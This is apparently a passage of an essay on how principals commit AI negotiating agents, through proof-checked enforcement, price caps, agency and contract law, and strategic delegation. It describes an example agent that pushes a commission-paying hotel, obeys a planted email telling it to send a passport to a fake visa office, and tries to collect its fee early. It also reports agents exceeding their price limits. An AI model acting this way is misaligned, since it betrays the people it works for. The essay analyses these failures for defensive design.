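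Suppose that the agent wants to book Hotel Aurora for the first night at €900. The Airlock first works out what the agent has to prove, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the obligation. Each tool comes with a model of what may happen while it runs. Write D(i, s, s′) if a call with input i that starts in state s may pass through state s′, and C(s′) if all the clauses hold in s′. The call is admissible in state s if

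- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and
- C(s′) holds for every s′ for which D(i, s, s′) does.

The first condition excludes calls that the model does not cover. Without it, such a call would pass automatically, since the model would list no outcome that could break a clause. The second condition also applies to states during the call, so a booking may not exceed the budget even briefly. The agent sees only part of the state, so it must prove that the call is admissible in every state that satisfies the clauses and matches what it can see.

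For Hotel Aurora, this is easy. Nothing has been spent, €900 is below €2,000, the recorded rating is 8, and a booking does not send the passport anywhere. The agent writes the argument in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a program can check line by line. If the proof is correct, the Airlock makes the booking and returns the result. If not, no booking is made, and the agent gets an error message and can try again. A second booking at €1,200 would have no valid proof, because the total would be €2,100.

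Prices and messages can change while the agent prepares its proof. Between the agent's calls, the Airlock runs a control routine that reads the state and, if necessary, closes the contract to prevent a breach. The agent must therefore prove that its call will still be admissible after up to n runs of this routine. If the check takes longer than n runs, the agent needs a new proof.

The paper describes a badly behaved agent working under the contract. The agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. No rating is on record, so no proof can succeed. The agreed model then rates the hotel 5, and asking again returns the same 5 because the Airlock records the first answer. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a false visa office, and the Airlock rejects that call because the recipient is not on the list. The Airlock does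 not need to detect either the conflict of interest or the attack.

The agent also tries to collect the fee before the visa has arrived, but settlement requires proof that the agent has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. Once the agent supplies that proof, the Airlock pays the €300 without asking the family, so the family cannot withhold it. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

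Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it submits. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The tool models cover everything that can actually happen during a call.
3. The control routine starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and keeps them true between calls.
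4. The Airlock runs exactly as specified.

None of these assumptions is about the agent, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker has hijacked it. The second assumption looks the hardest to meet because it depends on how outside companies behave. If a hotel can add a €150 charge that the booking tool's model leaves out, the agent could validly prove that a €1,950 booking fits the budget, but the family would owe €2,100. The ratings require similar trust, because the proof establishes only that the agreed model gave the hotel at least 7, and a hotel with flattering photos might get that score without deserving it.

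The theorem also doesn't establish that the contract is a good one, and Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement cannot repair an agreement with the wrong terms. In their own example, the clauses and the goal, as written in symbols, do not require the three hotels to be in the same city or the price to be reasonable. An agency could book a partner hotel rated 7 at €650 a night and collect its fee, even if a better one next door cost €200.

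Simple limits can go wrong in the same way. AP2 defines the maximum payment in cents, and one of its examples correctly gives $200 as 20000. Another gives the maximum as 100.50, which code that follows the definition would read as about one dollar.

The travel session is an illustration with schematic proofs, so it does not show how often a real agent would find the proofs it needs. Checking a proof takes little computation, but finding one may take a long search, and an agent that cannot find one has to give up an action that may have been safe. The paper also covers only one agent under one contract.

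### What rigid limits cost

One of Liu's rule-based agents never conceded anything, and the rival broke off 97% of their negotiations. The agent achieved faithful success in 13% of scenarios, mostly those in which walking away was correct.

The script accounts for much of this, because the rival changes its limit mainly in response to evidence and requests for a supervisor. From the fifth turn on, the rival also leaves after two proposals in a row far beyond anything it could accept. Firmness therefore had little chance to work as it does for Schelling's house buyer.

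Agents that conceded by a fixed rule, in steps of 10% or 30%, did little better, reaching 15% and 13% respectively. Neither ever offered evidence or asked for a supervisor. Liu's careful program did far better. It also refused to go past its reservation price, but it used every other move available. A firm limit on price seems to do little harm if the agent stays flexible in how it argues.

Limits also go out of date. In Liu's scenarios where the principal tightened the limit partway through, 13% of the agreements that models reached afterwards met only the old limit. A guard that reads the current limit before each acceptance would prevent this. A signed mandate is harder to correct, because the old signature still authorises the old amount. AP2 recommends setting the shortest expiry the task allows, which reduces the problem but requires the user to sign more often.

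A limit can also become too strict. Suppose the buyer in the sale between 60 and 100 has bound its agent to pay at most 65, and the seller's cost then rises to 70. A sale would still create a surplus of 30, but the limit prevents it. If the buyer can easily lift the limit, the seller has less reason to take it seriously. The same difficulty arises with Cognizant's arbiter, because any change in what the buyer wants requires a new deal.

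An agent's offers can reveal a limit that it never mentions. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent may pay up to $3,000 for health insurance. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, so the increases shrink from $250 to $100. If each further increase is again 40% of the one before, the offers level off at about $3,017, and the insurer can estimate the budget to within 1% with simple arithmetic.

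Rani tested this on 3,000 simulated negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Three kinds of machine-learning model were trained to predict the budget from the course of the negotiation. Their predictions were within about $300 of the actual budget, or 5% of the range, in 82% to 83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle of the range.

Rani's defence adds random noise to each offer, with less noise in later rounds. This cut the models' accuracy to between 33% and 40%. An attacker that adapted to the noise reached only 34%, compared with 33% for the same type of model without adaptation. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97% to 90%, and negotiations took about 1.4 times as long. The final price rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the budget, which Rani reports as a slightly better result for the agent, although it means that a buyer like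 Alice pays more.

The simulated agents all followed the same concession formula, which ends exactly at the budget, so their budgets were unusually easy to infer. An LLM's offers may be more erratic. But Rani's attacker only watches, while a real rival could make offers designed to test where the agent stops, or combine what it learns over several negotiations.

The noise also conflicts with the cap. It can push an offer above the budget, so Rani's program cuts any such offer back to the budget. A rival that keeps seeing offers stop at exactly $3,000 can conclude that this is the limit. Rani's mathematical privacy guarantee is therefore for a version of the program that cuts offers back to a higher, publicly known ceiling, which Rani recommends in practice. But with a public ceiling of $3,500, the noise could make Alice's agent offer $3,100, which is more than she allowed it to pay.

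## What the law holds the principal to

Suppose the insurer accepts the $3,100 offer. Alice told her agent to stop at $3,000, but she may still owe the full $3,100, because a limit the other side doesn't know about often doesn't protect the principal. The law can also help a principal, because a rival has a reason to believe a promise if a court would make the principal pay for breaking it.

### When the agent signs at 120

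In the sale between 60 and 100, suppose the buyer privately tells its agent never to pay more than 100, and the agent signs at 120. If the agent were human, a common-law court would look for actual or apparent authority, either of which would bind the buyer to the contract. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably understands the principal to have allowed, so this agent had none above 100. Apparent authority exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead the other side to reasonably believe that the agent may make the deal.

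The outcome therefore depends on what the seller could reasonably believe. If the buyer presented the agent as its purchaser without mentioning a limit, and 120 is not a strange price for such goods, the buyer must pay and loses 20. If the buyer had told the seller about the cap, there is no contract at 120. The agent's own claim that it may go higher is not enough, because the seller's belief has to rest on something the principal did. A seller who planted an instruction in the agent's messages would also struggle to show that its belief was reasonable.

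Telling the seller about a limit thus gives the limit a legal force that a secret instruction lacks. This protects the buyer from an agent that exceeds the limit, but it does not commit the buyer to the limit. If the limit is 65 and the agent signs at 80, the buyer can still approve the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification.

A payment cap doesn't necessarily limit what the principal owes either. The payment company may refuse to transfer 120 while the seller still holds a valid contract at that price and can sue for its loss.

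When a human agent exceeds their authority, the principal can often claim compensation from the agent. A seller who turns out to have no contract with the principal can often sue the agent for claiming authority they lacked. Software owns nothing and can't be sued, so the principal or the seller bears the loss unless one of them has a claim against the company that supplied the software.

The law is unsettled on how far these doctrines apply to software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the leading American statement of agency law, which defines agency as a relationship in which the agent consents to act for the principal and under the principal's control. A program that is not a legal person cannot consent in this sense. A court could apply the rules on authority by analogy, or treat the program as a tool and its output as the principal's own act.

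### Rules written for automated contracts

American legislation takes the second approach. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms, in the wording of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*. A person and an electronic agent can also form a contract, for example when the person clicks a button knowing it will complete the purchase.

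The Act's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool and held its user responsible for the results. In their view, the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. They foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

Alice therefore cannot avoid paying the $3,100 merely because she never saw the offer. The Act lets an individual undo some errors made while dealing with someone else's program, but not an overpayment by the individual's own program. Alice would have to rely on ordinary contract law, including the law of mistake.

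The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for legislators. It has legal force only where a country enacts it. The law covers systems whose output is not fully predictable, which includes LLM agents. Four of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 5:** A contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed the system's actions.
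- **Article 7:** The parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Without such an agreement, an action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.
- **Article 8 (optional):** The other side may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.
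- **Article 10:** Using an automated system does not excuse a party from the consequences of breaking a legal rule.

Attribution only identifies the person behind an action, and other law determines what that person owes. But attribution does rule out the argument that the software acted on its own account, since UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools without independent will or legal personality.

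Article 8 could release the buyer from the price of 120, but only if both of its conditions hold. The first may become harder to meet as evidence accumulates, because a buyer who knows of Liu's results can hardly call an unauthorised deal unforeseeable.

The choice between agency law and Article 8 can decide a case. Suppose the buyer has told the seller about the cap of 100 but knows from its own tests that the agent sometimes ignores it, and the agent signs at 120. Under the rules on apparent authority, there is no contract, because the seller could not reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to sign at that price. Under Article 8 alone, the seller could rely on the signature, because the buyer could have expected it. UNCITRAL leaves agency law and the law of mistake in place. But if the software is only a tool, a court may conclude that agency law does not apply because there is no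 agent in the legal sense.

Businesses can reduce this uncertainty by contract, because the parties' agreement overrides Articles 7 and 8. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose with UNCITRAL, titled *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*. The May 2026 version is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

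### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how hard it can be to undo a bad deal between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, the standing offers that let others trade at any time. B2C2 traded there with a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely himself.

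On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped offering to trade ether for bitcoin. Over six days, the list of available orders shrank. Quoine's exchange software then wrongly classified two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

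The best price on offer came from B2C2. Boonen had given his program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market price was about 0.04, so that it could keep running if the exchange supplied too few orders to calculate a price from. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

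Quoine's terms said that a filled order was irreversible. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine had not given users enough notice of the statement for it to become part of the contract.

Quoine's main defence was mistake. A contract can be void if one side is mistaken about a term and the other side knows it, but here neither side knew that the trades were happening. The Singapore Court of Appeal reasoned that because both programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. It asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and whether he was acting to exploit this. The court considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place,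 because someone who discovers a mistake later and leaves the program running may also be exploiting it.

Boonen had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he did not know about the fault at Quoine. The four judges in the majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. The trades stood, and Quoine was liable for breach of contract.

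Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance thought this showed that the error was obvious and that Quoine should have been able to undo the trades. He also questioned whether Quoine had even apparent authority to sell bitcoin that one of the customers did not own, but the parties had not argued the point.

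The majority's test fits LLM agents poorly. Boonen chose the number 10, but nobody chooses each price an LLM agent offers. The relevant knowledge might belong to the company that trained the model, the firm that wrote the prompt or the person who started the negotiation. Mance's test avoids this problem because it does not depend on what a programmer foresaw.

The test could also favour firms that avoid learning how their agents win. Wang and colleagues selected their rival's prompts by profit alone, and a firm that did the same could truthfully say that it never planned to exploit anyone's error. The firm's position would be weaker if it then read the records and saw other agents selling at a loss. But an agent that a rival has persuaded to sell for 20 an item that cost 40 is not mistaken about the price. If the rival lied, the agent's principal would probably do better to base its case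 on the lie.

### What an agent tells the other side

An agent can also cost its principal money through what it says. *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) came before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, a chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

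The tribunal rejected this, holding that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of it against another. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what he had paid and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees.

The airline's real policy did not protect it, much as a private cap may not protect a buyer. But the tribunal based its award on negligent misrepresentation and did not treat the chatbot's answer as a contract. Moffatt won because he relied on the answer and lost money. If he had read the other page before booking, he would probably have had no claim. The ruling does not bind other courts.

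### A contract as a commitment

Suppose the seller has agreed to deliver next week at 80, and then a second buyer appears. If the seller breaks the contract and the first buyer can't get the item elsewhere, that buyer loses its gain of 20, and courts usually set damages at this loss. A seller who is certain to pay 20 will turn down an offer of 95, which brings only 15 more. But at 105, it can break the contract, pay the 20 and still be 5 better off. The higher the damages, the higher an offer must be before the seller gains by breaking its promise.

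In practice, the seller is not certain to pay. Let D be the damages, π the probability that a lawsuit succeeds in collecting them, g the seller's gain from breaking the contract and c the buyer's cost of suing. If each side pays its own legal costs and the seller's are small, the contract deters a breach only if

- πD > c, so that suing is worthwhile for the buyer, and
- πD > g, so that the seller expects to lose more than it gains.

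With D = 20 and π = 0.6, the expected payment is 12, and the seller does better by leaving for any offer above 92. If suing costs 15, the buyer will not sue, and the contract gives the seller no financial reason to keep its promise.

To commit to a limit such as 65, the buyer needs a contract with someone other than the seller. A promise to the seller to pay no more than 65 would be useless, because the seller would gladly release the buyer from it. Schelling's house buyer made his bet with a third party for this reason. Such a bet may fail in court today, since common-law courts often refuse to enforce a penalty for breach that is out of proportion to any legitimate interest.

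Ordinary price guarantees can have a similar effect. Suppose a seller has sold ten items at 80 and promised to refund those customers the difference if it later charges anyone less. Selling another at 70 would bring in a profit of 10 but cost 100 in refunds. A new buyer who knows about the guarantee has good reason to believe the seller won't go below 80. The earlier customers have little reason to waive their refunds, but the guarantee works only if they would find out about the lower price.

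### Where the legal remedy is too weak

The principal pays damages after the agent has acted. The prospect of paying gives a firm a reason to test its agent, cap its spending or withdraw it. It gives the agent no reason to avoid a breach, because the agent owns nothing that a court could take. The firm can write in the prompt that a breach would be expensive, but that is only one more instruction. Kolt doubts more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act at great speed and make decisions that people cannot interpret. Quoine and B2C2, for example, learned of their trades only the next day.

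Legal action is also slow and expensive. Moffatt could pursue a few hundred dollars because British Columbia has a cheap tribunal for small claims, but his case still took more than a year. B2C2 waited almost three years for the appeal ruling, and the courts had still not decided how much it would receive. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, because the price had risen so much that this would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. Hardly anyone would sue over a $22 item, which was the average price in Anthropic's office marketplace.

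A judgment is also of little use if the losing side has no assets, or keeps them in a country whose courts will not enforce it. A principal can exploit this by running its agent through a company that owns almost nothing.

On the open internet, a rival may not know whom to sue. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes open environments where agents meet unknown counterparties without a central authority governing them. Trading on Quoine's exchange was also anonymous, but each customer had a user number that could be used to identify the parties after a trade. A principal that wants strangers to trust its agent's promises needs to be at least that easy to identify, and to keep enough money where a court can reach it.

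## Making the agent's instructions known to the rival

Strategic delegation lets a principal influence a rival through the goals it gives its own agent. Economists developed the theory in the 1980s for firms whose owners hire managers. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) credits Vickers (1985) with the first analysis of strategic delegation between firms that choose how much to produce. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) showed that owners who care only about profit will almost never tell their managers to maximise it, as long as each manager knows the other managers' incentives.

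### A bonus for each unit sold

Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, and each lets an agent decide how many units to make. The price exceeds the unit cost by 12 minus the total output. If A makes x units and B makes y, A's profit is x(12 − x − y). For any y, A earns most by making (12 − y)/2 units. Likewise, B earns most by making (12 − x)/2. Both conditions hold when each firm makes 4 units. The price is then 4 above cost, and each firm earns 16.

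Now A tells its agent to maximise profit plus a bonus of 3 for each unit sold, and B's agent learns of this. A's agent acts as if each unit cost 3 less to make, so it makes (15 − y)/2 units. B's agent still makes (12 − x)/2. A therefore makes 6 units and B makes 3, at a price 3 above cost. A earns 18 and B earns 9. A human manager would expect A to pay the bonus, although A could lower the salary to offset it. A does not have to pay an AI agent the bonus, which is only a number in its instructions.

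A gains only because B cuts its output. If B did not know about the bonus and still made 4 units, A's agent would make 5.5, and A's profit would fall to 13.75.

A would also choose six units if it were a Stackelberg leader, a player that fixes its output first and lets the other respond. In Fershtman and Judd's model, the visible bonus makes each owner a Stackelberg leader towards the other firm's manager, even though the managers choose their outputs at the same time.

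A could instead order its agent to make exactly 6 units, but this would work badly if demand changed. Suppose demand falls, so that the price exceeds cost by only 6 minus total output. If A's agent has to make 6 units, the price drops to cost and A earns nothing. With the bonus, A's agent makes 4 units, B's makes 1, and A earns 4. Fershtman and Judd likewise argue that an owner who can't predict demand wants a manager who can respond to it.

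### When both firms add a bonus

B can also use a bonus. If A's bonus is s and B's is t, A makes (12 + 2s − t)/3 units and the price exceeds cost by (12 − s − t)/3. A's profit is the product of these two amounts, and it is highest when s = 3 − t/4. B's best bonus follows the same formula with s and t swapped, so both firms choose 2.4.

| A's bonus | B's bonus | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
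| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 18 | 9 |
| 0 | 2.4 | 10.24 | 17.92 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

With both bonuses in place, each firm makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52. Both would earn more without bonuses, but a firm that dropped its bonus alone would earn only 10.24. Customers benefit because the price falls from 4 to 2.4 above cost.

A fixed order has an advantage here. If A orders its agent to make exactly 4 units, B can't gain by adding a bonus, because A's agent won't respond to it. Fershtman and Judd show that B then does best to make 4 units as well, which leaves both firms with 16. But like the order to make 6, this order prevents A's agent from adjusting when demand changes.

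The incentive to add a bonus weakens as the number of firms grows. In this example, each firm would choose a bonus of about 1.07 if there were ten firms and about 0.12 if there were a hundred. In *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, all firms delegate when they choose output at the same time, but some do not when they choose in turn.

### Setting prices

Many sellers, such as online shops, set prices instead of quantities, and this reverses the effect. When A visibly commits to making more units, B makes fewer, but when A visibly commits to a higher price, B can raise its price too. A principal therefore wants its agent to be less eager to sell. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that delegation makes quantity competition more competitive and price competition more collusive.

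Suppose A and B now sell similar but not identical products. If A's price is x above cost and B's is y above cost, A sells 12 − 3x + 2y units, and B's sales follow the same formula with x and y swapped. Without delegation, both charge 3 above cost and earn 27. If both principals choose their agents' goals, each subtracts 0.8 from its agent's score for every unit the agent sells. Prices rise to 3.6 above cost and each firm earns 30.24, so here both firms gain from delegation while their customers pay more.

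Pricing software can go further by committing a firm to a rule for responding to its rival's price. Suppose A's program instantly matches whatever B charges, and B knows this. If both firms charge y above cost, each sells 12 − y units. B's profit is then y(12 − y), which is highest at y = 6. Both firms therefore charge 6 above cost and earn 36 each, as much as if one company owned both.

This works only if A really is bound to match. When B charges 6, A could charge 4, sell 12 units and earn 48. B would earn only 12, so it would not charge 6 if it expected A to undercut it.

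The higher profits come from customers, who now pay 6 above cost instead of 3 and buy 12 units instead of 18. Their total gain from trade (the most they would have paid minus what they actually pay) falls by 45, while the two firms' combined profit rises by only 18.

A and B don't have to agree on a price for this to happen. Fershtman and Judd left out contracts that reward a manager for a competitor's profits, partly because such contracts might be illegal as a tool for collusion. A matching rule can raise both firms' profits without that reward.

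### Promising to pay for an outcome

A principal can also commit to paying its rival for certain outcomes. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who commits both to an action and to such payments. To get the rival to take a particular action, the leader has to pay the difference between what the rival could earn from its best alternative and what it would earn from that action.

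In the quantity example, suppose A commits to making 6 units. B's best response is to make 3 and earn 9. If A promises B slightly more than 9 for making nothing, B accepts. A then sells its 6 units at 6 above cost and keeps almost 27 after the payment, compared with 18 without the promise. Competition law generally forbids paying a competitor to stay out of the market, but the same calculation applies to a bonus for early delivery.

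Sometimes payments work only in combination with a random action. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which the leader chooses Top or Bottom and the rival chooses Left, Middle or Right. The leader's payoff comes first:

| Rival's choice | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitments, the leader plays Bottom, which is better for it whatever the rival does, and the rival plays Middle, so the leader gets 0. Suppose instead that the leader commits to playing Top a third of the time and Bottom two thirds of the time, and to paying the rival 1 whenever the result is Bottom and Left. The rival then gets 2/3 on average from each of its three choices, so a slightly larger payment makes it choose Left. The leader's average payoff rises to just under 1/3.

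The leader needs both commitments. Without the payment, the rival prefers Right to Left whenever Bottom is possible. If there were no risk of Top, the leader would have to pay 2 to make Left as attractive as Middle, which would use up its entire gain.

The rival must know the odds but must not know which action the leader has drawn. If it saw that the leader had drawn Bottom, it would choose Middle and get 2. A principal using such a commitment therefore has to publish the rule for drawing an action but hide which action was drawn.

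### When the rival's information may be wrong

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's model, the rival sees the commitment perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight error in what the rival sees can destroy the advantage of moving first.

The quantity example shows why. Suppose A can make either 6 or 4 units, and B can make either 3 or 4. A's profit comes first:

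| | B makes 3 | B makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A makes 6 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |
| A makes 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

If B sees A's choice before moving, A makes 6, B makes 3, and A earns 18. Suppose instead that B only gets a report of A's choice, which is wrong 1% of the time. If B is certain A will make 6, it will treat a report of 4 as a mistake and make 3 anyway. But then A would do better to make 4 and earn 20, so B can't be certain A will make 6. If neither side randomises, the only stable outcome is for both to make 4, and each earns 16.

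Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this result depends on ruling out random choices. Suppose A makes 6 units 99% of the time and 4 units 1% of the time. A report of 4 is then as likely to be true as false, so B earns the same on average from either response and can make 3 units after about 49% of such reports. B always makes 3 after a report of 6. A then earns about 17.97 whether it makes 6 or 4, so it has no reason to change its odds. In this equilibrium, A keeps almost all of the advantage of moving first.

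With an error rate of 10%, A still earns 17.6 in the corresponding equilibrium. That equilibrium disappears above 20%. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated the equilibria for Bagwell's original numbers and found that the high-commitment equilibrium exists when the report is at least 75% accurate. When the report is 99% accurate, there are two other equilibria, one in which the leader rarely commits and one in which it never does.

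The mathematics alone doesn't determine which equilibrium people will play. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested which one students in Berlin would play in a game much like the one above. The leader wrote down a choice and then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the follower would get a true or a false report. Each of three groups had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds for money and never met the same opponent twice.

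| Error rate | Leaders who committed in round 1 | Leaders who committed in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In another session with a 10% error rate and ten rounds, the number of leaders who committed rose from 3 of 11 to 9. Followers mostly believed the report. In the sessions with errors, only 16 of the 212 responses to a report that the leader had committed matched the prediction of Bagwell's equilibrium. Leaders learned that followers believed the reports, which made committing worthwhile.

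These results suggest that publishing an agent's instructions could still be useful even if rivals occasionally misunderstand them. But the errors in the experiment came from a random draw that the leaders couldn't influence. A firm publishes its agent's prompt itself and may have a reason to publish a false one.

The rival may also choose not to check the agent's instructions. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader's action removes the value of commitment. If B is sure that A will make 6 units, it has no reason to pay to check, and A can then make 4 without B noticing. The value of commitment returns in models where the players sometimes make mistakes. Reading a short prompt costs an LLM agent very little, but finding out how the prompt makes another agent behave may take many test runs.

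### Instructions that the rival cannot see

Most principals keep their agents' prompts private. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a secret contract can't serve as a commitment if everyone knows the principal could get the agent to act just as the principal would.

In the quantity example, suppose A claims to have given its agent the bonus of 3, but B cannot check. If B believes the claim and makes 3 units, A does best by telling its agent to maximise profit alone. The agent then makes 4.5 units, and A earns 20.25 instead of 18. B can work this out in advance, so it ignores the claim. Each firm then makes 4 units, as if neither had delegated.

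Katz added that his conditions typically do not hold in practice. Contract terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk can also commit the agent in its dealings with others. For an AI agent, the developer's training may play a similar role. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an online shopping experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), in which a model's earlier alignment training could override what the user wanted. If a rival knows which model it faces and that the model usually refuses to bluff, the rival has some reason to believe the agent, even without seeing the prompt. The rival can also use its knowledge of the model against the principal, for example if the model is known to give in easily.

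The rival may not need to see the contract every time. According to *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) showed that delegation can regain its value if the rival has some chance of accurately observing the contract.

The decision to hire an agent can itself be informative. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keeps the rest. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who negotiates in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1.

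Now suppose the responder can hire a delegate for a total cost of $1. The proposer can see the delegate but not the delegate's contract. A soft delegate, who accepts any offer, would be offered only $1, leaving the responder with nothing after the fee. So hiring a delegate makes sense only if the contract rewards the delegate for rejecting $1. A proposer who reasons this way offers $5, and the responder keeps $4. In another equilibrium, the proposer assumes that any delegate is soft, so the responder never hires one, but Koçkesen and Ok consider that assumption unreasonable.

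This reasoning is much weaker for AI agents. People use them to save time, and running one often costs very little. A seller who meets a buyer's AI agent therefore can't conclude that the buyer gave it tough instructions.

### How LLMs respond to visible instructions

Strategic delegation works with AI agents only if the instructions change how the agent plays and the rival responds to that change. There is good evidence that instructions change how agents play. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* describes a study by Phelps and Russell (2025) in which prompts gave LLMs cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish roles. The roles changed how much the models gave away, how often they cooperated and how they responded to their partners' behaviour.

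There is less evidence on how rivals respond. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, both sides knew how patient each agent was supposed to be, and patience had the strongest influence on how they split the surplus. This fits the theory, but a patient agent may also do well because it holds out longer, whatever its opponent knows. Separating the two explanations would require running the same negotiations with the patience levels visible and with them hidden.

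*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies visible instructions more directly. LLM agents write Python programs to play games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each side receives the other's source code before the game starts. The LLMs wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it, and their assigned goals influenced the strategies they chose. So at least some LLM agents can use an opponent's instructions when these are written as code. A prompt is harder to use because its effect also depends on the model that receives it.

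In these games, the code that the opponent reads is also the code that plays. Prompts come with no such guarantee.

### Publishing a prompt and then replacing it

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with an irreversible instruction as a device that commits the player to a strategy. But a prompt is easy to reverse. A can publish the prompt with the bonus, wait for B to plan for 3 units, and then swap the prompt for one that tells the agent to maximise profit. This raises A's profit from 18 to 20.25 and leaves the published copy unchanged.

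Changing a human manager's contract in secret is harder than changing an AI agent's prompt. The manager has to agree to the change, may want compensation for a lost bonus, and may tell others. Fershtman and Judd assume that such contracts stay in force for a long time and that managers would eventually learn each other's incentives through repeated dealings. Koçkesen and Ok assume that the principal and the delegate cannot renegotiate once the game has started. These assumptions are not safe for an AI agent, because its owner can change the prompt without anyone's consent.

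The temptation to change the prompt arises at different times in different settings. In the sale between 60 and 100, a buyer who has published a limit of 65 is tempted to raise it only if the seller refuses 65. In the quantity example, A is tempted to change the prompt when B has believed it and cut its output. A rival in B's position has more reason to be suspicious, because A has a reason to break the commitment even when it succeeds.

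Repeated dealings can reduce A's temptation to replace the prompt. Replacing it brings A an extra 2.25 once. If B and other rivals then stop believing A's prompts, A earns 16 instead of 18 in each later round. The swap therefore costs A more than it gains if A expects at least two more rounds and values later profits about as much as current ones. This deters A only if its rivals would find out about the swap. In the quantity example they would, because the price would be 4.5 above cost instead of 3. In a private negotiation, a seller who receives an offer of 70 from an agent with a published limit of 65 also knows that the agent isn't following that limit. But if the published instruction is about how fast to concede, a single negotiation may not reveal whether the agent followed it.

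The principal may also not want to publish the whole prompt. If a buyer's prompt includes "the item is worth 100 to us, but never pay more than 65", publishing it reveals the buyer's reservation price and encourages the seller to ask for a higher limit. If the buyer publishes only the part about 65, the seller can't rule out another line that allows the agent to pay 80 if the seller refuses to sell for 65. It is safer to write a prompt that contains no private information and publish all of it, but a rival can still use the full text to rehearse against a copy of the agent, as the profit-seeking rival of Wang and colleagues did with its targets.

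A waiting period would make swapping the prompt less useful. If a change takes effect only after a day and the deal closes within an hour, the principal can't change the instructions in time. This would bring back some of the delay that made Schelling's absent board of directors effective. But the rival needs a reason to believe that the principal can't skip the wait, as well as technical proof that the agent is running the published prompt and that no other software can change the agent's decisions.

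## Escrow, smart contracts and attested hardware

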